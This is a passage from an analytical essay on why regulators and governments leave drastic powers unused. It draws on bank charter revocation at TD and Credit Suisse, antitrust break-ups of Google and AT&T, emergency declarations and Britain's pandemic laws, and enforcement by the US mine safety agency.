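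Lindsay had run out of capital and TD had not, but the two banks also differed in size. A neighbouring bank could easily take over Lindsay's one office in Oklahoma, while few if any banks could have quickly absorbed TD, which had about $434 billion in American assets. When no other firm can take over, closing a firm hurts many people who did nothing wrong.

### How the harm grows with size

When a regulator closes a firm, its customers lose the service until they find another supplier. A large firm's customers will usually wait longer, because rivals can take on only so many at once. Suppose the firm has C customers, each loses v dollars for every month without the service, and rivals can together take on r customers a month. The last customer waits C/r months and the average customer waits half as long, so the total loss is

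v × C² / (2 × r)

Doubling the firm's size therefore quadruples the loss. The benefit of closing the firm probably grows more slowly. If its misconduct does b dollars of harm per customer, closing it prevents b × C of harm, and closure is worthwhile only if

C < 2 × r × b / v

In the hypothetical case below, customers lose $100 a month, rivals can take on 100,000 customers a month, and the misconduct does $200 of harm per customer.

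| Customers | Average wait | Customers' loss from closure | Harm that closure prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Half a month | $5 million | $20 million |
| 400,000 | 2 months | $80 million | $80 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5 months | $500 million | $200 million |

The largest firm does ten times as much harm as the smallest, yet it is the one the regulator should leave open. The problem may be worse in real markets, because a dominant firm has few rivals to take on its customers. The firm can make the same calculation, so it has less reason to believe a threat of closure. This may partly explain why "benign big guns" were so common among the Australian agencies that regulated large companies.

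The result depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of customers. A chemical plant with three customers could still poison a city, so closing it might be right no matter how long those customers had to wait.

### Ending a bank's charter

Congress passed a law in 1992 that lets regulators end a bank's charter, its licence to operate, after a money-laundering conviction. Regulators had recently shut down the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had allegedly served Saddam Hussein and the Medellín drug cartel. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, the OCC must announce that it intends to end a national bank's charter and schedule a hearing after such a conviction. Before deciding whether to close the bank, the OCC must consider how much senior executives knew, whether the bank co-operated and improved its controls, and whether closing it would threaten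 the local community's access to banking.

Regulators had never used their power to revoke a bank's licence over money laundering in 32 years, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used*. Riggs National Bank pleaded guilty to a related crime in 2005, but another bank had already agreed to buy it. HSBC in 2012 and U.S. Bancorp in 2018 signed deferred prosecution agreements, which let a company avoid a conviction if it meets certain conditions.

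The best evidence of why prosecutors held back comes from the HSBC case. Drug cartels had laundered more than $881 million through the bank. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found from internal Treasury records that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution. Senior officials overruled the section because they feared serious damage to the financial system. The report's harsher judgements call for some caution because it concerned a Democratic administration and the committee did not formally adopt it.

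TD's offences were also serious. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), the bank left trillions of dollars of transactions unmonitored between 2014 and 2024, and customers laundered about $671 million through its accounts. Five employees took payments to help move $39 million of criminal proceeds to Colombia. But the 1992 law did not apply, because TD Bank pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, and it was its holding company that pleaded guilty to breaking the rules on anti-laundering programmes and cash reports.

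| Conviction | What the OCC must do about the charter |
|---|---|
| Bank, for money laundering | Announce its intention to end the charter and schedule a hearing |
| Bank, for breaking programme or cash-reporting rules | Decide whether to hold a hearing |
| Bank, for conspiracy (TD Bank) | Nothing under this law |
| Holding company, for any of these (TD's parent) | Nothing under this law |

American Banker's *Warren slams DOJ for side-stepping tougher action against TD* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the charges "absurd legal gymnastics". In its December 2024 reply to her, the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that no American bank had previously pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It had consulted the OCC, two other American regulators and Canada's banking regulator, and had weighed the evidence and the harm a prosecution might do to employees, shareholders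 and the public. The department did not say in its letter whether prosecutors chose the conspiracy charge to avoid a hearing.

Chopra wrote in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors* that some plea deals since 1992 were "designed to technically sidestep" the law. In December 2024 he proposed closing the gap. Under his discussion draft, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks, would begin proceedings to end a bank's deposit insurance after any conviction related to money laundering, including conspiracy. He noted that such proceedings could end in a milder measure, such as a ban on offering new insured accounts.

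Even a hearing might do considerable damage. Daniel Stipano, who worked at the OCC for 30 years, told American Banker that a hearing would be "very disruptive" for any significant bank and could affect the wider economy. Depositors might well move their money as soon as the OCC announced it, long before anyone had decided to close the bank. Congress intended harm to the community to be weighed against the bank's conduct at the hearing, but with large banks, prosecutors have weighed that harm privately and earlier, when they choose the charges.

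David Weber, a former enforcement official at the OCC and the FDIC, called the regulators' record "kind of outrageous" and blamed a fear of putting people out of work. That fear is reasonable for a bank of TD's size, but it is a weaker excuse for never having used the power against any bank, large or small. A small bank convicted of laundering might, however, find a buyer before regulators act, as Riggs did.

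### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, was about to fail whatever Swiss officials did. Customers withdrew so much money in October and December 2022 that the bank came close to insolvency, and withdrawals became critical again in March 2023 after several American banks failed.

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had prepared to put Credit Suisse through *resolution*, a procedure for dealing with a failing bank without an ordinary bankruptcy. It would have wiped out the shareholders, turned bonds into new shares, and kept the bank running under its new owners. Instead, on 19 March, the authorities arranged for UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, to take over Credit Suisse. They relied partly on emergency legislation as a substitute for the power designed for failing banks.

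FINMA (2023) said that the takeover of Credit Suisse was the fastest way to stabilise the situation and carried less risk. Switzerland's finance minister did not want her country to be the first to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). The next country would have the same reason to hold back, so a power can stay unused partly because nobody has used it before.

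Later reviews differ on whether the resolution would have worked. The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for resolving banks, concluded in October 2023 that the Swiss had "an executable alternative" to the takeover, though it accepted that a resolution, like any solution, would have involved some uncertainty (FSB, 2023). An expert group writing for the Swiss Federal Department of Finance left open whether the plan could have worked at all. The Board was in effect assessing its own standards, so the expert group's doubt probably deserves more weight.

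*Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, credits the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. The authorities had all come to prefer a merger, but negotiations were difficult, and they kept resolution, temporary public ownership and a forced merger in reserve. After holding 79 hearings and reading more than 30,000 pages, the inquiry could not establish which they would have chosen if the talks had failed. It also found that the rules for large banks concentrated too much on Switzerland and had not prepared officials for a sudden loss of confidence.

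UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse protected its creditors and kept its services running, so it is hard to say that the authorities overlooked a danger. But the takeover also made a future failure of UBS harder to handle, because UBS is now many times larger relative to the Swiss economy than comparable banks are elsewhere, and no other Swiss bank could take it over.

The United States also has a special power, never used, to liquidate large financial firms. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for firms whose ordinary bankruptcy would threaten the financial system. In most cases, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend using it, and the Treasury secretary must then agree after consulting the president. There have been few clear occasions to use the power, so it may not count as dormant.

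The closest example is from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* describes how the FDIC took them over under ordinary banking law, ran them as temporary "bridge" banks and then sold them. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, roughly half as much as TD, so officials can evidently close a large bank if customers can keep using their accounts. But it was expensive, and officials had to set aside the usual limits on FDIC spending to protect deposits above the insured amount. Both banks were also already failing, so officials had little choice but to act.

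### Google and AT&T

American judges have been reluctant to break up companies, even though this should in principle be easier than closing them, since the parts can keep serving customers. In 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year. It asked for clearer evidence of a "significant causal connection" between the company's illegal conduct and its market power before a judge imposed such a remedy. It also noted that most earlier break-ups had involved companies formed by mergers, which are easier to separate. It contrasted these with a 1953 case in which a judge refused to split a shoe-machinery maker that did all its manufacturing at one plant.

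Judge Amit Mehta faced a similar choice over Google. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome web browser. In September 2025 he refused, because Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He also doubted that Chrome could be separated from Google without becoming a worse product.

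His order instead bans exclusive contracts and requires Google to share some search data with competitors. He did not ban payments for default placement, because losing the money could badly hurt the companies that receive it. The risk of harming bystanders therefore influenced the milder remedy too. Some of those bystanders, such as the browser maker Mozilla, depended on payments that had helped keep the monopoly in place.

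In a separate case about the technology for selling advertising on websites, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had built illegal monopolies. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange, where publishers auction space to advertisers. At the closing hearing in November 2025, Brinkema was concerned about how long a sale might take, particularly if Google appealed. Rules on Google's conduct could take effect sooner.

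Being large and hard to replace does not always protect a firm. The American telephone company AT&T had about a million employees and provided most of the country's local and long-distance calls. The Justice Department sued it in 1974. The Defense Secretary urged the government to drop the case because the military relied on the network, but in January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone businesses. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

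AT&T's structure made its breakup much easier. Its 22 local telephone companies were already separate corporations with their own equipment, staff and state regulators. The settlement grouped them into seven regional firms, while AT&T kept its long-distance, manufacturing and research businesses. Customers kept the same telephone lines, and the companies had almost two years to prepare. The breakup also addressed the government's accusation that AT&T used its control of local lines to obstruct long-distance rivals.

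AT&T also agreed to the break-up. The judge had refused to dismiss the case in 1981 and said the evidence suggested the company had broken the law, so AT&T could expect to lose. In return for its agreement, the settlement lifted an older ban on entering the computer business. Google, by contrast, fought the sale of Chrome. It is hard to say which difference mattered most, but a judge who wanted to split Google would have had to design the separate companies first, whereas in the AT&T case they already existed.

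### Can milder remedies do the same job?

If closing or splitting a large firm does too much harm, a regulator might get most of the benefit from something less drastic. The OCC tried this with TD, in an order that froze the bank's total assets at their level on 30 September 2024 (OCC, *Fact Sheet*, 2024). TD also needs the OCC's approval to open branches or enter new markets. If it misses its deadlines for repairing its controls, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion, in the first year, with further cuts each year after that.

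An asset cap is a strong power that does little harm to bystanders. Existing customers keep their accounts, while the owners lose more the longer the bank takes to fix its problems. The cap also lets the OCC increase the pressure gradually, which it could not do by threatening the charter alone.

TD has at least spent a lot of money on fixing its controls. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that this work cost the bank US$561 million in 2026 and that TD expects to complete its planned actions in 2027. The head of its American business described the controls as much stronger than a year earlier. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reports that profits in the United States were growing quickly, and TD plans to open 100 more branches there by the end of 2028 if regulators approve. The order evidently did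 not cripple the bank, but the spending figures don't show whether less criminal money now passes through it.

Orders without an asset cap had already failed at TD. The OCC and another Treasury agency took action over the bank's weak anti-money-laundering controls in September 2013, but most of the conduct in its plea agreement came afterwards.

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion in February 2018, after employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. In reply to a March 2019 letter, regulators told senators that the bank had still not met its obligations under earlier orders, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022). The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, once it was satisfied with the bank's improvements. The cap probably gave Wells Fargo a reason to finish them, but that took more than seven years, and we don't know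 how long a similar bank would have taken without a cap.

The clearest case in which milder measures were not enough is Credit Suisse, which collapsed despite repeated action by FINMA. From 2012 the regulator reprimanded the bank nine times, completed 11 enforcement cases against it and filed 16 criminal charges. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and found 382 problems, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks.

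FINMA says it had exhausted its legal powers. The parliamentary inquiry disagreed, and regretted that FINMA had never withdrawn its recognition that Credit Suisse met the standard of proper business conduct required for a Swiss banking licence. The inquiry also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. Without that concession, Credit Suisse would have fallen just short of the requirements in 2021 and far short in 2022. The case is poor evidence against milder remedies in general, because FINMA had weakened one of them by relaxing the capital requirements.

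AT&T avoided a breakup in 1956 by settling an earlier antitrust lawsuit. It agreed to license its existing patents without charge and to stay out of most other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that other companies then built more inventions on those patents, but it found no such effect in the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. The remedy did a lot of good but didn't solve the problem that had led to the lawsuit, and the government sued again in 1974.

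### Making closure possible

Each of these cases suggests a way to reduce the loss from closing a firm by changing one term in the formula. A ready buyer or a temporary operator raises r, the number of customers who can move each month. A plan that keeps the service running during the change lowers v, the amount each customer loses. If the firm has separable parts, the regulator can close only the part that is causing harm, which reduces C. In the example, closing a unit with 100,000 customers would cost customers $5 million, compared with $500 million for closing the whole firm.

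These measures can work against one another. Selling Credit Suisse to UBS protected customers immediately but left Switzerland with one much larger bank and no domestic buyer for it. A temporary operator avoids making a rival larger but needs money and people who know how to run the business. Keeping parts of a company separable may make it work less well if those parts benefit from sharing staff and systems, as Chrome does with Google.

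Officials have to prepare before a crisis, and a written plan may not be enough. FINMA admitted that some of the recovery measures it had approved for Credit Suisse could not be carried out as planned. In September 2025, two and a half years after UBS took over Credit Suisse, FINMA (2025) thought it could keep UBS going in a crisis by turning its bonds into shares, but found that the bank's separate emergency plan could not yet "be regarded as executable".

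## Why do governments declare some emergencies and avoid declaring others?

When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, Swiss officials relied partly on emergency legislation instead of using the procedure designed for failing banks. That legislation was a *substitute power*, a legal route, often with fewer safeguards, that officials use in place of the power designed for the situation. The best evidence on how governments choose between such routes comes from national states of emergency, which temporarily give a government extra powers, usually at the expense of parliament, the courts and civil liberties.

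A government may gain a great deal of power by declaring an emergency, whereas a safety regulator gains little by closing a plant. Needless emergency declarations are therefore at least as serious a worry as failures to declare real ones.

### Scoring the rules

About nine in ten national constitutions have rules for declaring an emergency. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) describes an index that the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built to compare these rules. Three of the index's six parts measure how easy it is to declare an emergency: who has to take part, who has to approve it, and how many kinds of event can justify it. The other three measure what the executive gains: whether it can suspend basic rights, whether it can dissolve parliament, and whether it can seize property or censor the media.

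Each of the six parts is scored from 0 to 1. The average of three parts gives an ease score, and the average of the other three gives a gain score. Bjørnskov and Voigt call the ease score a "cost" score, although a higher value means an emergency is easier to declare. In Kazakhstan the head of the executive can declare an emergency without anyone's approval, whereas in Liberia both chambers of parliament must approve. The worldwide average across all six parts rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011, so constitutions have become more favorable to executives.

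At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018). Governments declared more emergencies after natural disasters when the constitution made it easier to do so. An easier procedure made no such difference after political turmoil, such as a coup or an uprising. A likely reason is that a government fighting for survival will go through almost any procedure, while one dealing with a flood can often manage without a declaration. Political turmoil led to more declarations when the country was also in an economic crisis.

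Countries whose constitutions have no emergency rules declared emergencies significantly more often than other countries did. Countries without these rules usually rely on ordinary statutes, which a government with a majority can rewrite to suit itself. But they are a small minority and may differ from the rest in other ways.

### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so researchers could compare how governments responded to much the same threat. Italy declared an emergency on 31 January 2020, and by 10 May, about half of the world's governments, 99 in all, had declared one. In *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether the spread of the disease or the political rewards of an emergency better explained which governments declared one. They followed 158 countries and estimated, for each day, the odds that a government that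 had not yet declared an emergency would do so.

The table shows their main coefficients as changes in those odds. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, and the range shows the statistical uncertainty.

| Change | Odds of declaring multiply by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gain score 0.1 higher | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Ease score 0.1 higher | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Twice as many recorded infections | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
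| Twice as many hospital beds per person | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2.3 |

Governments that stood to gain more power were clearly quicker to declare an emergency. Having full power to dissolve parliament rather than none adds a third of a point to the gain score, which would multiply the daily odds of a declaration by about 15. That figure is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range is about 4. Ease of declaring had no clear effect overall. It seemed to matter more in democracies than in autocracies, but the estimate for democracies alone was too imprecise to confirm this.

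Bjørnskov and Voigt's own results contradict their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant". Doubling the number of infections had about the same effect as a 0.1 rise in the gain score, and infections doubled many times that spring. Hospital capacity did not seem to matter, even though many governments said they were acting to protect their hospitals. Both the disease and the prospect of more power probably influenced governments.

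### Ruling by decree instead

A government that doesn't declare an emergency may still use drastic powers. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without declaring a state of emergency. India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. Earlier governments in both countries had badly misused emergency powers, so a formal declaration would have been very unpopular. Vietnam's prime minister ordered nationwide distancing by directive. *Expectations and Vietnam’s responses during COVID-19* quotes two constitutional scholars who objected that the directive restricted rights without the declaration that the constitution requires.

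Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether this was a general pattern. They scored how far each constitution let the executive make law without parliament, then split countries at the median for decree powers and for the gain score. The table shows the share of each group that declared an emergency.

| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies with a low gain score | 79% | 41% |
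| Democracies with a high gain score | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracies with a low gain score | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracies with a high gain score | 57% | 20% |

In democracies, leaders who could already rule by decree were less likely to declare an emergency, as we would expect if decrees are a substitute for declarations. The paper makes the same claim about autocracies, but the evidence there is mixed, because autocracies with a low gain score declared more often when their decree powers were strong. These comparisons use simple percentages, with no adjustment for wealth, infections or anything else that might differ between the groups.

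A government that chooses not to declare an emergency may still act. Other scholars had accused the presidents of Brazil and the United States of doing too little to protect people from the virus. Bjørnskov and Voigt accept that some governments did too little, but point out that many effective measures do not require a declaration. A count of declarations would therefore group a government that ignored the virus with one that locked down the whole country by decree without declaring an emergency.

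### Britain passes over its emergency law

Britain has no single written constitution, so the index cannot score it. Bjørnskov and Voigt explain in *State of Emergency* (2024) that they left out ordinary statutes because governments can change them too easily to be bound by them. Britain's general emergency law, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, is an ordinary statute. Part 2 of the Act lets ministers make emergency regulations when, for instance, an event "threatens serious damage to human welfare". The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could.

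Because the power is so broad, Parliament put a "triple lock" on it. There must be an emergency, the regulations must be necessary and urgent, and they must be proportionate. The regulations take effect at once, but they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away, it has to be recalled.

In March 2020, UK ministers responded to Covid-19 with two laws other than the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They took the first, a new Coronavirus Act, through Parliament in three sitting days. It ran to more than 340 pages but contained no power to lock down England. The day after it became law, ministers imposed a lockdown under the second, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The safeguards in the 1984 Act were very different from those in the 2004 Act.

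| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Public Health Act 1984, urgent procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What regulations can do | Almost anything an Act could | Protect against disease |
| When they take effect | At once | At once |
| Longest time in force | 30 days, then ministers must make them again | Whatever period ministers choose |
| Can Parliament amend them? | Yes | No |

By spring 2021, ministers had made more than 100 sets of regulations under the 1984 Act, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021). The great majority of all coronavirus regulations became law before any member of Parliament had seen them.

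Ministers gave several reasons for not using the 2004 Act. Michael Gove said it was for an "unexpected bolt from the blue", not a threat that developed gradually. Lord Bethell, a health minister, told the committee that using the Act would have carried a severe risk of losing in court because the government had known the pandemic was coming. The UK Government's *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee’s report on COVID-19* added that existing powers are always preferable, and that Parliament's ordinary procedure for approving such regulations takes six to eight weeks. That delay explains why ministers used the urgent procedure in the 1984 Act, but not why they preferred that Act to the 2004 Act, under which regulations also take effect at once.

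The argument about surprise is weak too. The 2004 Act covers an emergency that "is about to occur", which implies ministers may see it coming. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, point out that Parliament expressly considered pandemic flu when it debated the Act, and that pandemic flu topped the government's register of national risks. They argue that ministers rejected the law best suited to the crisis.

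Section 21(5) of the 2004 Act provides a better defence. It rules out emergency regulations if existing law could do the same job without serious delay. Two former Supreme Court judges, Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, told the committee that this clause might have been an obstacle, and the committee agreed. Moosavian and colleagues reply that no minister claimed the clause had stopped them. But the government said it preferred to use existing powers, which is close to the same argument. The clause would have mattered less if the 1984 Act was inadequate, and some lawyers argued that parts of the lockdown regulations went beyond the powers it gave. Still, a clause meant to restrain ministers gave them a legal reason to use an Act with weaker safeguards.

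The minister Penny Mordaunt told the House of Commons that the 30-day limit was too short, which is the most direct evidence that the safeguards themselves put ministers off. Moosavian and colleagues also suspect that the government wanted to avoid the courts, because judges can strike down regulations under the 2004 Act that violate human rights. That explanation is less convincing, since judges can also strike down regulations under the 1984 Act. Devolution may have been another reason. The 2004 Act lets the government in London make rules for the whole country after consulting Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, even if they disagree.

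The committee thought that using the 2004 Act for a few weeks, while Parliament considered a new law properly, could have improved oversight. It did not think the Act would have been a "panacea", however. The Act's powers are much broader than those in the 1984 Act, and every regulation would have had to be remade each month, so they would have reached Parliament in rapid succession or in large batches.

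### Unused since 2004

In March 2022, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* reported that the emergency powers in the Act "have never been used". Ministers had considered them during the pandemic and decided they did not need them. The review recommended that the government keep relying on specialised laws wherever possible and leave the powers and the triple lock unchanged. No use has come to light since. In July 2026, the government asked for views ahead of the next review, due in 2027. Its paper, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, still describes the powers as a last resort.

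The government did not use these powers during the pandemic, which was at least arguably an occasion for them, so they look dormant by the usual test. But it did respond to the danger, imposing some of the tightest restrictions in its peacetime history by other means.

Strict safeguards can't fully explain why the 2004 Act has gone unused. It replaced the Emergency Powers Act of 1920, which governments used 12 times, according to the Bennett School's *The history of emergency legislation and the COVID-19 crisis* (2020). The last time was in 1974, so the older Act also went unused for its final 30 years. During that period Parliament passed separate laws for energy, electricity and other sectors, which gave ministers more specialised powers. The triple lock probably strengthened an existing habit of leaving general emergency powers unused.

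### Unlawful emergencies

Safeguards can also fail because governments ignore them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or 13 percent, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules for declaring it, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it going too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them.

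A 2021 working paper version of the study similarly found more unlawful emergencies in countries whose parliaments have two chambers, but only in an analysis of 97 emergencies that followed domestic events. With so few cases, a handful of countries could strongly influence the result.

One explanation is that leaders bypass a legislative chamber when they expect it to refuse approval. Serbia's government did something like this in 2020, although its parliament has only one chamber. The government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, declared an emergency four days later, and argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to confirm the declaration as the constitution required.

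But the correlation could arise even if second chambers don't provoke anyone, because a constitution that requires more approvals contains more rules to break. A president who declares an emergency alone breaks the law in Liberia but not in Kazakhstan.

A second chamber might also prevent lawful declarations without affecting unlawful ones. Suppose two countries each face 20 crises. The country without a second chamber makes ten lawful declarations and two unlawful ones, so 17 percent of its declarations are unlawful. In the other country, the chamber discourages six of the lawful declarations, leaving four lawful and two unlawful. The unlawful share is now 33 percent, although the chamber caused no abuse. We can't tell from a list of declarations whether the chamber did any good, because that depends on whether the six discouraged declarations were needed.

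During the pandemic, by contrast, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. Perhaps law-abiding governments panicked in an unfamiliar crisis. Countries with a strong rule of law may also have more exact rules and more open records, which would make violations easier to find. Either way, the earlier finding about autocracies evidently does not hold in every kind of emergency.

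### How far the correlations go

At least in the pandemic study, the disease cannot have produced the emergency rules, because countries wrote their constitutions before Covid-19. But something else may have produced both the rules and the declarations. For instance, a country with a long history of dominant presidents might write a generous emergency clause and also elect leaders who are quick to use it. Changing the clause would then have less effect than we would expect from the numbers.

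A more alarming result has the same problem. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found that more people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, even after accounting for how many people each disaster affected. A 0.1 increase in the gain score was associated with about 8 percent more deaths. They think the most likely explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to expand their power. Yet the link was no stronger where the government had declared an emergency. If misuse of declared powers were causing the extra deaths, we would expect a stronger link in those cases, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

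In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. States of emergency probably help some leaders weaken democracy, but a violent crisis could also cause both the declaration and the democratic decline.

The evidence on press freedom fits the idea that governments have substitutes for emergency declarations better than the idea that declarations are the main danger. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 132 incidents against journalists early in the pandemic, such as arrests and crackdowns on supposed fake news. They write that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. But governments that had declared an emergency were not clearly more likely to restrict the media than those that had not. Among autocracies, 52 percent of those with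 generous emergency rules arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of the rest. Democracies showed no clear difference.

### Guarding one route and not the others

A safeguard can reduce the use of a power without reducing emergency rule. Suppose a government values acting in a crisis at 10 units. It puts the drawbacks of declaring an emergency, scrutiny and lost votes, at 6 units and those of acting by decree at 8, so it declares. If parliament then adds safeguards that raise the drawbacks of declaring to 9, the government will switch to decrees. Researchers would record one fewer emergency, but the public would live under much the same restrictions with less oversight. The government will take neither route only if the drawbacks of each exceed 10.

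The British case is the closest real match, and it suggests that a substitute law need not be worse in every respect. The 1984 Act had weaker safeguards but also gave ministers much narrower powers. Trade laws can be narrow too, yet officials have used export controls to stop an AI model.

Safeguards on one power can therefore discourage officials from using it while leaving them free to use powers with fewer safeguards. The Lords committee recommended that regulations made in any national emergency, whichever Act they were made under, should normally expire after three months unless both Houses renewed them. The government declined to adopt this as a general rule, replying that an expiry date was "only one method" of limiting how long regulations last and that different cases could call for different approaches.

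## What has brought long-unused powers into use?

In April 2011 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines, began using a power against repeat offenders that Congress had given it in 1977. A year earlier, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia had killed 29 miners. The disaster seems to explain the change, although three fatal accidents in 2006 had not led MSHA to use the power. Other regulators have acted because they got clear evidence quickly, because a statute obliged them to, or because a new government wanted something the power could achieve.

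### Mines with a pattern of violations

MSHA's power applies to mines with repeated "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury. The agency first notifies the operator that its mine has a *pattern of violations*. If an inspector finds another serious violation within 90 days, the inspector must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it. Each later serious violation leads to another order until a complete inspection finds none, so a mine with many hazards could face repeated stoppages.

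The best account of why this power lay unused is the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). MSHA took almost 13 years to write the rules. It proposed a set in 1980, withdrew them in 1985 after complaints that they were vague and complex, and finished a second set in 1990. The 1990 rules added two limits that the statute did not require. MSHA would count only violations that had become final, after any appeal, and it would warn a mine's operator and allow time to improve before issuing a notice. Some commenters objected that operators would contest every serious violation to delay a notice. MSHA replied that fair warning was essential because the sanction was so severe.

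For nearly 17 years after that, district offices screened mines annually and never issued a notice. In early 2006, accidents at the Sago, Darby and Aracoma mines killed 19 people. An internal review of the Sago accident called the screening criteria ineffective, and MSHA built a computer model to find the worst mines. It ran the model five times between 2007 and 2009.

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
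| Model identified a potential pattern | 89 |
| MSHA sent a warning | 68 |
| District manager recommended a notice | 9 |
| MSHA enforced a notice | 0 |

Ten of the 21 mines that got no warning were left out because managers had capped the number each office could select. At one point the cap was one mine per field office and three per district. Managers were worried about the staff time that monitoring would take.

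The nine recommended mines escaped for several reasons. In three cases, the department's lawyers reviewed the violations because they expected legal challenges, and officials then downgraded some of them. In three others, the commission that hears mine operators' appeals changed the violations. One of those three mines had already received the only notice MSHA issued, in 2008. MSHA gave another mine more time because it had a new owner, and let the last two off after considering factors such as staff training and the operator's own safety audits.

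The warnings may still have done some good. To avoid a notice, a mine had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30 percent or to the national average, and most of the 68 apparently did. But MSHA also reported that eight of the ten mines spared by the caps later improved their rates without any warning. Mines picked for an unusually bad two years will often look better afterwards whatever the regulator does. Operators who submitted an improvement plan got at least another month before MSHA decided. The agency accepted one plan that was a single page of bullet points, and it never checked whether operators carried out their plans.

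Upper Big Branch shows both weaknesses. MSHA warned the mine in December 2007, and the mine cut its violations enough to avoid a notice. By 2009 it again met the criteria, but a programming error left it off the list.

After the explosion, the chairman of the House labour committee asked the Inspector General to investigate. When the findings came out in September 2010, MSHA's head, Joe Main, announced new screening criteria, according to the committee's page on the *Robert C. Byrd Mine Safety Act* (2010), a bill Congress never passed. The following April, with the statute and the 1990 rules unchanged, MSHA issued notices to two coal mines, one in Kentucky and one in West Virginia.

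The explosion probably sped up a change that was already under way. Main, a former safety director of the miners' union, took office in October 2009, and MSHA began discussing how to revise the criteria the next month. The 2006 accidents had led to a new model but no enforcement, perhaps because nobody in charge was willing to defend a notice against the operators. The larger death toll in 2010 and a public audit made inaction harder to justify, so we can't tell how much Main's appointment would have achieved on its own.

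In 2013 MSHA removed both limits it had imposed on itself. It could now count violations that operators were still contesting, and it no longer had to send a warning. Instead, operators could check their own records against published criteria.

Mines did become safer, but it is unclear how much the notices contributed. By MSHA's count, the number of mines that met its screening criteria fell by roughly three-quarters between 2010 and 2014. Deaths in coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 8 in 2016. But over the same period the industry lost well over a third of its workers, and from April 2010 MSHA also made surprise inspections at troubled mines. In May 2014, two miners died at Brody Mine No. 1 in West Virginia, seven months after it received a notice. MSHA has not been good at testing its own methods. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil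 Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine* (2019) concluded that the agency had never established whether its fines, which totaled more than $1 billion between 2000 and 2017, deterred anyone.

### Two groundings of the Boeing 737

The FAA rarely grounds every aircraft of one type, though it did so with the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. But it regularly orders airlines to inspect or repair aircraft, sometimes before the next flight, so officials who ground a fleet are using a stronger version of an order they often issue. Even so, they took much longer to ground the 737 on one occasion than on another.

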